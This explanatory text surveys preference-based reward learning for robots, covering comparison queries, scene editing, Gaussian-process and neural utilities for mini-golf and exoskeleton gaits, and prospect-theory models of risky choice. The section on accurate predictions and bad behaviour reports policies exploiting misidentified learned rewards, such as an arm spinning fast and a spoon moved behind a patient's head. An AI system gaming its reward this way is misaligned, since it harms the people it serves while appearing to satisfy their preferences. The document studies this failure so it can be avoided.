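The researchers tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm in two scenes. In the first, the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The relevant features are the distances to all three and how directly the utensil points at the person. The distractors are a sponge, a banana, a soup can and a sugar box. In the second, the arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. The relevant features are the distances to both, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup, and the distractors are an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

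A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two relevant features, and then answered comparison queries. To score the learned weights, Merker and colleagues averaged the true utility of the 20 test trajectories that the weights ranked highest, and scaled the result by the range of utilities in the test set.

Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated user had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil pointed. This was the best of many results, so the averages are a better guide to what a user could expect.

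Holding only the irrelevant weights near zero helped, but less than the full method did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding the misleading estimates for neglected features. An unedited Gaussian approximation of the posterior did worse than the standard method, so the edits more than made up for the information lost in the approximation. The method was at a disadvantage when the variation test wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, because it discarded a good estimate and then had to relearn it from the answers.

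Explanations had a more mixed effect. With two neglected features, adding explanations to the new prior made little difference. With one, performance rose quickly and then fell. The weight vector must stay inside the unit ball, so as the weight on the named feature grows, the others have to shrink, and nothing in the answers counteracts this. In all four settings, the standard prior with explanations ended up performing worse than the standard method without them. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention as the neglected feature becomes clear, but they have not tested this.

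### People who demonstrate and people who choose

In the first paper's user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. Beforehand, the robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, performed its current best movement, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The learned weights improved by 0.021 on the normalised scale when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.016 when it performed its own movement and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

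Part of this advantage came from the software, because it had information about which feature to emphasise in the demonstrations only in the third condition. When the researchers gave it this information in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The instruction to focus on the distance to the laptop was also ambiguous. Some people demonstrated a reasonable working distance, which was closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could.

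For the comparison study, Merker and colleagues told 12 participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Each participant tried both the ordinary and the new prior, with and without explanations. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a task in which the laptop was the neglected feature and ten about a task in which the person was. They watched the options in simulation because letting a real arm perform arbitrary movements would be unsafe.

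Both the new prior and the explanations improved the learned behaviour (p < 0.001 for each). They helped about equally on their own, and each made the other more effective. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and the purpose of the questions easier to understand (p = 0.026), and they lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants did not feel better able to express themselves, and they did not significantly prefer any of the four conditions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features independently.

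The combination of prior and explanation beat the ordinary method by 5.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, a very large effect for a study of people. The effect is probably so large because the design left participants little room to differ. They gave no demonstrations, so everyone started from the same simulated ones, and the software received the correct three groups instead of having to infer them. Participants also knew from the aims that a greater distance was better, so a person asked to focus on the laptop only had to see which arm stayed farther from it.

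The researchers also compared participants' workload with that of people in the earlier study who had given demonstrations after an explanation. Physical demand was much lower for choosing than for demonstrating (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant (17.4 against 24.2, p = 0.205).

Finally, a physical Franka arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. All learning took place beforehand in a simulated copy of the kitchen, and after ten questions the arm performed the highest-ranked movements. With the new prior, it kept the knife clear of both the cat and the stove, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. The standard method brought the knife much closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when they had neglected the stove. When the neglected feature was the knife's orientation,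 the standard method did as well as the new prior. The available movements included many different orientations, so questions about orientation were easy to find.

A simple feature can also misrepresent what people see, as the one for the stove did. The software measured the knife's distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well. The visible difference between some movements was smaller than the difference in their scores.

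### Changing the scene to expose a trade-off

Explanations direct a person's attention to a feature, but the options must also differ in a way that reveals its weight, and in many scenes they can't. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the software alter the scene. The highway method already searched over starting positions and the other car's actions, and CRED extends the search to details such as where objects lie on a table or which surface covers a street.

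The inner part of the search samples many weight vectors from the posterior, keeps a varied subset, and finds the best trajectory for each. It then selects the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. Each option is therefore what some plausible person would want, as in Wilde and colleagues' regret questions. The outer part searches over scenes with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scenes tried so far and uses it to choose the next.

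Whether a choice reveals how much someone minds asphalt depends on the scene. For a delivery robot, Tung and colleagues used weights of −1.0 for path length, −5.0 for distance on asphalt, −2.0 on grass, and −0.1 each on paved paths and concrete. If all distances have the same unit, a metre of asphalt lowers utility by 6.0 and a metre of paved path by 1.1. A direct asphalt route of 100 metres then has a utility of −600 and a paved detour of 200 metres has −220, so a customer with these weights prefers the detour. Someone with an asphalt weight of −2.0 would also prefer the detour, because the direct route would have a utility of −300. If the software repaves half of the direct route, its utility rises to −355 for the first person and −205 for the second, so the first still prefers the detour but the second prefers the direct route.

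In simulation, CRED learned faster than methods that kept the scene fixed. For ten simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true utilities over a grid of feature values reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivery routes. Choosing scenes at random usually did worse than searching for them, although random movements in random scenes were competitive on the delivery routes.

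Twenty-five people then answered six questions per method on the tabletop and delivery tasks. The researchers told them to avoid passing over electronics in the tabletop task and to avoid asphalt in the delivery task, and mentioned that grass might be less energy efficient. For the tabletop task, the true weights were −2.0 for electronics, −1.0 for path length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. The table gives medians for CRED, for random movements in random scenes, and for a method that keeps the scene fixed and varies the movement that is best under the current posterior mean.

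| Measure | CRED | Random movements and scenes | Variations on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true utility, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true utility, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly better than both alternatives in every comparison except tabletop accuracy against random scenes, where its lead was not significant. How comfortable the questions are for people matters as much as accuracy here, because random movements that looked competitive in simulation were harder for people to interpret. Tung and colleagues name the heavy computation needed to search for scenes and movements as a limitation.

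The correlations are also easier to achieve than they look. If every feature varied over the same range on the grid, the correlation would equal the alignment between the two weight vectors. A learner that put all its weight on electronics would then score 0.89 in the tabletop task, and one that put all its weight on asphalt would score 0.91 on the delivery routes. The actual ranges probably differ, so these figures are only a rough guide. But a high correlation may mean little more than that the software has recovered the one rule participants were given.

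In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) also let a person change the scene, keeping the robot's movement fixed while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. When a cup stood next to a laptop, corrections to the arm's movement could not show which of the two the robot should avoid, but moving only the laptop could. One of their models learned the right answer from such edits. The method learns the feature itself, as a neural network. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the method has yet to be tested in a user study.

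### What an assigned utility can test

Both main user studies score people's answers against a utility that the researchers chose, which gives an exact measure of success. Basu and colleagues, Bıyık and Sadigh, and Bıyık and colleagues let people answer according to their own preferences, so they had no true weights to check the learned ones against.

When researchers assign participants a linear utility, they test whether people can apply a rule to pairs of movements and whether the software can recover that rule from a few answers. They cannot test whether people's preferences are linear, because they chose the rule themselves. Answers that reflect a participant's own different view count as errors. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers in the tabletop task came from people who did not follow the instructions. This may be right, but their utility counts every point of the path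 that lies over electronics, so five points are five times as bad as one. Someone who thought any pass over a laptop was equally bad, however long, would also have looked like an outlier.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, likewise trained participants to answer according to given linear utilities, in this case for mushrooms. They acknowledge that some preferences may not break down into preferences about individual features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about bounciness, colour or size.

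The two 2026 studies also do not show how people neglect features. In the comparison study, Merker and colleagues simulated this neglect by setting one rationality parameter to zero. In the earlier study, the researchers reminded participants of every aim so that they would care about them all. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier version of CRED, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) explicitly assume that the robot knows the features and that the true utility carries over to new environments. To test the second assumption on real preferences, researchers would have to let people answer for themselves and check whether any one set of weights predicts their choices in scenes the software has not yet used.

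## Mini-golf and exoskeleton walking: utilities that are not linear

In the coffee-carrying and delivery studies, participants answered according to linear utilities that the researchers gave them. People's own preferences are often for a moderate amount of something, such as a medium step length, which a linear weight on step length cannot express. Several groups have therefore tried more flexible utilities, which fit such preferences better but are harder to learn and check.

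### A preference that peaks in the middle

Suppose someone walking in a powered leg exoskeleton tries steps of 10, 15 and 20 cm and likes 15 cm best. Let $x$ be the step length in units of 10 cm.

| Step length | $x$ | Utility $wx$ | Utility $12x - 4x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.0 | $1.0w$ | 8 |
| 15 cm | 1.5 | $1.5w$ | 9 |
| 20 cm | 2.0 | $2.0w$ | 8 |

With the utility $wx$, a positive weight makes the longest step best, a negative weight makes the shortest step best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal. The last column adds $x^2$ as a second feature, which gives the 15 cm step a utility 1 higher than either alternative. With $\beta = 1$, a walker with this utility would choose the 15 cm step over either alternative 73% of the time.

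Each time this walker chooses 15 cm over 10 cm, the linear learner's estimate of $w$ goes up, and each time she chooses 15 cm over 20 cm, it goes down by the same amount. After equal numbers of both choices, the most probable weight is zero, which wrongly implies that she doesn't care how long her steps are. Further answers only increase the learner's confidence in that weight.

The squared feature fixes this while keeping the utility a weighted sum, so the posterior still has a single peak and the methods for choosing questions still work. The best step length is $-w_1/(2w_2)$, so each person's ideal can be learned from their answers. For example, a walker whose favourite is 12 cm could have weights of 9.6 and −4. The speed feature of the simulated highway car had the same shape, but the engineer had fixed its peak at the speed limit, so only the importance of deviations from that speed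 could be learned from the answers.

The engineer has to foresee the peak before adding quadratic terms. A quadratic curve also falls equally fast on both sides of its peak, although a person may mind a step that is 5 cm too long more than one that is 5 cm too short. It has at most one peak, so it cannot describe someone with two separate favourites. The number of weights also grows quickly. Six gait parameters with all their squares and pairwise products need 27.

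### A utility without a fixed formula

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues avoided choosing a formula in 2020 by using a Gaussian process, which describes a utility by its values instead of by weights. Before any answers, it treats the utilities of any set of trajectories as jointly normally distributed. A function called the kernel determines how closely the utilities of two trajectories are related:

$$k(\Psi_i,\Psi_j) = \exp\left(-\theta\,\lVert\Psi_i-\Psi_j\rVert^2\right).$$

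Here $\Psi_i$ is the feature list of trajectory $i$, and $\theta$ sets how fast the correlation between two trajectories' utilities falls as their features move apart. With $\theta = 4$ in the step-length example, the utilities of 15 and 16 cm have a correlation of 0.96, those of 15 and 20 cm 0.37, and those of 10 and 20 cm 0.02. The only assumption about the utility function's shape is that similar trajectories have similar utilities. The researchers also adjust the kernel so that one arbitrary trajectory has a utility of exactly zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility.

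Under the probit model, the probability that a person picks A over B is $\Phi\big((f(A)-f(B))/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where $f$ is the utility, $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve and $\sigma$ the noise in judging one option. After an answer, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation to replace it with a Gaussian process, taking the most probable utilities as the mean and calculating the spread from how sharply the probability falls around them.

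Suppose the walker picks 15 cm over 10 cm and then 15 cm over 20 cm, with $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$ and the plain kernel above. The most probable utilities are 0.54 for 15 cm and −0.12 for both 10 cm and 20 cm. These two answers cancelled out in the linear model, but here they produce a peak at 15 cm.

The same calculation gives a 40 cm step a utility of 0, which is higher than the utility of a 20 cm step, although the answers contain no evidence that 40 cm is comfortable. Far from the data, the estimate returns to its starting value and the uncertainty is as large as it was at the start. Software that uses only the estimate would not account for this uncertainty.

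The researchers choose questions by information gain, as they did for the home robot arm. With linear utilities, the software can sample a set of weights once and score every trajectory with it, but a Gaussian process would need fresh samples for each trajectory. They therefore derived a formula that needs none. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the estimated utilities, $g$ the variance of their difference, and $h(p)$ the entropy in bits of a choice with probability $p$. With $c = \sigma\sqrt{\pi\ln 2}$, the score is

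$$h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+g}}\right)\right) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+2g}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{c^2+2g}\right).$$

As before, the first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second is the person's, and two identical options score zero. In the step-length example, before any answers, comparing 10 cm with 11 cm scores about 0.07 bits, and comparing 10 cm with 30 cm scores about 0.54 bits.

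### The mini-golf robot

Bıyık and colleagues tested this on a Fetch robot that hits a ball towards eight targets. They fixed some of the arm's joints, so a shot had only two features, speed and angle. Ten people, aged 19 to 28, each gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations.

A utility that is linear in speed and angle can only favour hitting harder or softer, and further left or further right. Whatever the weights, its best shot therefore lies near a corner of the area the robot can reach, never at a target in the middle. A linear utility could have worked with the distances to each of the eight targets as features, but someone would have had to tell the robot where the targets were.

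Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 for each of three methods and 5 random ones for testing. They then watched the best shot according to each method and rated it from 1 to 9.

| Method | Correct predictions on test questions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear utility, questions by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |
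| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). The ratings are the stronger evidence, because the accuracy figures rest on only 50 test answers, of which the Gaussian process predicted 37 correctly and each alternative 31. The two alternatives tied on accuracy but differed by 1.7 points in their ratings, so accuracy on random questions is a poor guide to how good the recommended shot will be.

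The task was good for showing the weakness of a linear utility, which could not recommend many of the best shots. A quadratic utility with five weights could also have put its peak on a target in the middle, but the study did not include one. In simulations with the highway car and the ball tosser, the researchers drew true utilities that were either linear or quadratic. The linear model performed erratically when the true utility was quadratic. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster than the Gaussian process, which eventually caught up. The researchers suggest letting the software keep a probability that the true utility is linear and choose its questions accordingly, but leave this to future work.

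The method still needs features, and only a few of them, because computation becomes heavy as their number grows. Someone also has to choose $\theta$. If it is too small, the utility cannot vary sharply enough to separate neighbouring targets, and if it is too large, each answer gives almost no information about shots other than the two in the question.

### Comfort in a walking exoskeleton

The mini-golf researchers knew what a good shot was and hid it from the software, but nobody knows in advance which exoskeleton gaits are comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) worked with Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton with 12 powered joints for people with impaired legs. Engineers can compute gaits that keep it stable, and can set properties such as step length. But no one understands well how those settings relate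 to what users like, so it would be hard to write down sensible features of comfort.

Computing a gait is slow, so the researchers computed a library of gaits in advance over a grid of settings. Their method, CoSpar, keeps a Gaussian process over the gaits' utilities. In each round, it samples one or more complete utility functions from the posterior and has the user walk with the best gait under each. Gaits that are probably good are tried often, and gaits about which little is known are tried occasionally, because some sampled functions favour them.

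CoSpar concentrates on gaits that the user is likely to enjoy, rather than asking the most informative question, because an exoskeleton user has to walk every option. A driving study can show a passenger a terrible manoeuvre on a screen without putting them through it. In simulation, CoSpar learned a sharp peak around the best gait and estimated the rest of the utility only roughly, as its designers intended.

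Users also cannot try two gaits at once, so they compare from memory. They are asked, for example, whether they liked this trial more or less than the last one, and may say that they have no preference. Comparing each gait with the one before gives 149 comparisons in 150 trials, whereas splitting the trials into separate pairs gives 75.

Users can also suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. The software records the suggested gait as preferred to the one they have just tried, and can give this record less weight than an ordinary comparison. In simulations with 100 random two-dimensional utilities and 150 trials each, suggestions helped in every setting, and learning was slowest with separate pairs and no suggestions. The simulated suggestions always pointed toward higher true utility, but those of real users may not.

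Three people then used CoSpar to find their preferred step length on the real exoskeleton. After 20 trials, each ranked three gaits without knowing which was which. The method settled on similar but distinct step lengths for the three, and Tucker and colleagues report that it consistently found gaits that users preferred. Three people are enough to show that the procedure works on a real machine, but too few to measure how much comfortable gaits vary in a population.

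A Gaussian process over a grid becomes impractical with more settings, because ten values for each of six settings would give a million gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, introduced LineCoSpar, which explores one line through the space of settings at a time. They report that it needed few samples both in simulation and with people. In the human data, they also found that preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic a gait is, meaning how far it relies on momentum instead of careful balance, while utilities differed between users. An engineer could turn such a measure into a feature, so a flexible model can also help to find features for a simpler one.

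Software that looks for the best gait seldom tries the others, so its results mostly don't explain why that gait is best. In 2021 Li and colleagues addressed this with ROIAL, which aims to learn a user's utility across a region of acceptable gaits. Bıyık's dissertation includes this kind of learning, in which users compare options and also give ordinal feedback, placing each option in a category such as bad, neutral or good. The categories add information because comparisons alone don't show whether the better of two gaits is comfortable or merely less unpleasant.

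### A learned feature beside the hand-written ones

A Gaussian process makes the whole utility flexible, but Katz and colleagues kept the weighted sum for the simulated highway car and let a neural network supply one extra feature. The utility at each moment is

$$r(x) = w_{hc}^\top\phi_{hc}(x) + w_{nn}\,\phi_{nn}(x),$$

where $\phi_{hc}$ holds the four hand-written features and $\phi_{nn}$ is the output of the network. The network receives the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. It has one layer of 100 units, and its output lies between −1 and 1 so that its size is comparable to that of the other features.

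Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, which the software chose using only the hand-written features. For each person, 70 answers trained the network and the other 30 were used to pick the best five of 40 training runs. Choosing among runs on separate answers was an important protection against fitting noise, because the network has 601 parameters, far more than each person's 100 answers. Another 75 questions, the same for everyone, tested how well the utility predicted new choices.

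Predictions improved by between 2% and 21% for 14 drivers. The gain was small for people whose choices the hand-written features already predicted well, and the one driver with no improvement had the highest initial accuracy. One would expect this if the features were adequate for some people but left out something important for others.

It is harder to say what the network had learned, because it had four inputs and the researchers could plot only slices of it. For one driver, the learned feature was highest when the car pointed straight down the road, dropped near the other car and outside the lanes, and peaked just to the left of the other car. This one learned feature combined parts of lane keeping, heading and collision avoidance, so the weight on the hand-written collision feature no longer measures how much this driver cares about collisions. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured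 turning right, and the hand-written heading feature had to cancel this.

The map was also identical in front of the other car and behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input combining relative position and relative speed, they found that this driver preferred to be in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for everyone. A flexible feature can combine its inputs in new ways, but it cannot recover information that an engineer left out.

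With the learned feature, the best trajectories also varied more between drivers, and all were safe except that of the driver for whom training had failed. The researchers chose each trajectory from 10,000 candidates and judged the chosen ones by inspection. The drivers did not rate them, so the study provides good evidence that the learned feature improves prediction, but not that anyone would prefer the resulting ride.

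### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Better prediction may not lead to better behaviour, and a flexible utility can predict preferences well and still produce bad behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network utilities on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to maximise each learned utility and, for comparison, the true utility.

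| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned utility | Success with the true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on an arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned utilities consistently scored the bad behaviour above the behaviour trained on the true utility, so the training algorithm had worked as intended. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High joint speeds were correlated with slightly better scores in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far outside the range of those data.

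The feeding task shows how such a mistake arises. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reduce the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. This is the same as reducing the distance while the spoon stays in front. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth has a signed difference of −10 cm, so a utility that rewards smaller values ranks it above a spoon at the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

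More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because both explanations fit them equally well. The large data set was also less varied than it sounds, since 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. *Causal confusion* means learning a cue that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so an agent could learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

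Tien and colleagues found that removing inputs that did not affect the true utility greatly improved the robot's behaviour in the reaching task. When simulated users made noisy choices, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high but behaviour became much worse, and models with 99.5% accuracy sometimes led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Missing inputs were just as damaging in the feeding task, where success fell from 97% to 4% when the learned utility had no information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A robot trained on the true utility with the same missing information succeeded 99% of the time.

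For the itch-scratching task, adding a hand-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place helped, but more comparisons and a larger network did not. This is a good argument for hand-written features, because each one builds in knowledge that the comparisons may never reveal. However, a linear utility would have learned the same mistake if an engineer had given it the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance.

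A simulated user gave all the answers in these experiments, which makes the failures more worrying because even perfect answers were not enough. Tien and colleagues suggest asking for new comparisons during training, so that a person would eventually see the spoon behind the head. They also tried penalising behaviour that strayed from the training data, but the version they tested made performance worse.

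### Neural utilities that keep track of their uncertainty

To ask about the spoon behind the head, the software needs an estimate of its own uncertainty, which an ordinary network doesn't provide. The usual remedy is to train several networks and measure where their predictions differ, which multiplies the computation required. Zhou and Bıyık proposed a method that needs less computation, PreferenceEKF, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

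A network with two layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 parameters, and a normal distribution over all of them would need a table of more than 16 million variances and covariances. PreferenceEKF restricts the network to a much smaller set of possibilities,

$$\theta = Az + \theta_*,$$

where $\theta_*$ is a starting network, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers and the fixed matrix $A$ turns them into changes to all the parameters. The table for $z$ has only 40,000 entries. To find $A$, the software trains the network briefly on eight answers and extracts the main directions in which its parameters moved. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

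The method then updates the distribution over $z$ with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. Here the quantity is the parameters, and each answer is a measurement. The filter approximates the curved choice formula with a straight line at the current estimate, which gives a simple update rule. An answer changes the parameters most when the predicted choice was close to 50/50. The method never revisits old answers, whereas the competing methods retrain on all of them after each new one.

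Zhou and Bıyık tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. Simulated users answered 60 questions and made mistakes in roughly 5% to 15% of them. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers significantly better than three of the four methods it was compared with, including a set of five separately trained networks. It predicted about as well as the fourth (p = 0.064), which samples only the last layer of the network, but took 12 minutes instead of 780. In the one task where they checked, its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies of answers better than those of any other method on one of two measures.

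PreferenceEKF did only slightly better with questions chosen by information gain than with random ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.077). Two other ways of choosing questions gave it no advantage over random ones. Most of the method's lead therefore came from how it learned from the answers, although tracking uncertainty is also meant to improve the questions.

The researchers also trained robot behaviour on the learned utilities. All the methods gave similar results, about as good as training on the true utility or slightly worse. These results look much better than the failures in the feeding and reaching tasks, but the robot learned only from recorded trajectories and could not try new movements, so it had less chance to find something like the spinning arm. The experiments do not show whether tracking uncertainty would have prevented such exploitation, and Zhou and Bıyık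 leave using it for that purpose to future work.

The method is sensitive to its noise settings. With some settings, its predictions improved over the first few questions and then got worse, and with others they hardly improved at all. The researchers could tune the settings on simulated users, but a robot with only 60 answers from one new owner would have little data for tuning them.

Real answers were even harder to predict than simulated ones. On comparisons from many online participants, none of the five methods predicted choices well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Bıyık attribute this to participants wanting different things, which a single-peaked distribution cannot represent. They may well be right, but the test cannot separate disagreement between people from other ways in which real answers differ from simulated ones.

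## Risk and similar options: tests of the rational-user assumption

A more flexible utility does not help if the formula that turns utilities into choices is wrong. Earlier experiments had already challenged the noisy-rational model, because some people could not tell two movements apart, overlooked a feature or wanted different driving in different situations. Two papers from 2020 show that even attentive people with settled preferences can depart from the model when outcomes are uncertain or several options are nearly the same.

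### Choosing between a safe option and a gamble

A comparison query usually shows two complete movements, so the person knows how each one ends, but a driver deciding whether to overtake has to choose without knowing the outcome. The standard way to extend the noisy-rational model to uncertain outcomes is to put each option's expected utility into the choice formula, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Lowering $\beta$ makes the choice more random, until at $\beta = 0$ both options are equally likely, but the model never makes the option with lower expected utility the more likely choice.

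Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give a simple case where this goes wrong. If people can have \$100 for certain or an 80% chance of \$130, they tend to take the \$100, although the gamble pays \$104 on average. The researchers therefore replaced expected utility with cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, a reward $R$ feels like

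$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & \text{if } R \ge 0,\\ -\lambda(-R)^{\eta} & \text{if } R < 0.\end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are below 1, the difference between two large amounts feels smaller than the same difference between two small ones. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also misjudge probabilities, so that a probability $p$ of a gain counts as

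$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and losses follow the same formula with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. With several possible gains, the theory applies $w$ to the probability of doing at least that well and takes differences, which is why it is called cumulative.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, which are $\alpha = \eta = 0.88$, $\lambda = 2.25$, $\gamma = 0.61$ and $\delta = 0.69$. With these values, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

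| True probability | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if it is a gain | 6% | 13% | 26% | 42% | 61% | 79% |
| Weight if it is a loss | 4% | 11% | 26% | 45% | 67% | 85% |

In the example, \$100 feels like $100^{0.88} = 57.5$ and \$130 like 72.5. The 80% chance counts as 61%, so the gamble is worth 44.0, less than the certain \$100. With a rationality parameter of 0.1, the noisy-rational model predicts that 60% of people take the gamble, while prospect theory predicts that 79% take the \$100. Nearly all of this disagreement comes from how people weight the 80% chance. If they weighted it correctly, the gamble would be worth 58.0, slightly more than the 57.5 for the certain \$100.

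### A yellow light and a tower of cups

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 online participants to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Accelerating risked a \$500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions gave this probability as a number, some gave the record of 380 earlier cars, and some gave no information. People had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

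If the ticket is the only cost, accelerating costs \$25 on average when the chance of a red light is 5%, and \$475 when it is 95%. Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice at 95%, and the two models fitted the answers equally well there (p = .67). At 5%, stopping was the worse choice based on the fines alone, and only prospect theory could predict it as the more likely answer. The fitted model did so by exaggerating both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it.

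The researchers scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones, so lower scores are better. Across all conditions, prospect theory scored −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3.

Stopping at the red light does not show that people misjudged the odds, because they may be considering the danger to other drivers as well as the \$500 ticket. A linear utility with an added feature for running a red light would also predict stopping.

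In the cup-stacking task, a person and a Fetch robot arm build a tower from five cups. A stable tower earns 20 points and never falls. An unstable one takes less work and earns 105 points, but falls 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 points on average. Kwon and colleagues first showed 50 people online five videos of each kind of tower and asked them to choose one. Most chose the stable tower. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the research puts the figure at 84% for the preliminary studies.

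In the online study, prospect theory scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model −1.3, where lower is better. If 84% of people choose one tower, a 50/50 prediction scores about −1.4, so the noisy-rational model did no better than a coin toss. But prospect theory had several parameters to fit a single percentage, and the researchers scored it on the same answers they used to fit it. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, it would have favoured the unstable tower by 15.7 to 14.0, because it treats a 20% chance of success as 26%. The result shows that prospect theory is flexible enough to describe these choices, but not that it would have predicted them.

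Ten people then worked with the physical arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot using the noisy-rational model and one with a robot using prospect theory. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot planned for the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to change course. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less far (p < .05 for both). They also found it more efficient, and preferred it by a small margin (p < .07). A robot that predicted each person would repeat their most common choice in practice might have done as well, but the study did not include one.

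The best evidence for prospect theory comes from a smaller experiment, because it tested the models on choices not used to fit them. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they had a 5% chance of being in a different maze with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's choices in one game and used them to predict that person's choices in the other. Prospect theory's predictions were significantly better (p < 0.05).

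Most participants also took a risk in one choice and avoided one in another. Twelve of the 17 gave up 2 certain points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen took a safe 0.9 points, with a 5% chance of 0.1 more, over 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier option was worth more on average. A general dislike of risk explains only the cautious choice. Giving too much weight to a 5% chance explains both, and Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values predict what the majority chose in each case.

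### How risk distorts the learned weights

Kwon and colleagues gave their models the rewards and used the models to predict people's choices. A system that learns preferences has to infer the rewards, and it may mistake a person's distorted view of probability for a strong preference.

Suppose a passenger weighs the risk of a collision as in the bottom row of the table. When the risk is 1%, she acts as if it were 4%. A learner that assumes expected utility can match her choices at that risk by setting the collision weight to four times its true value. But she treats a 50% risk as 45%, so the same weight would greatly exaggerate her dislike of a collision, and no single weight fits both cases.

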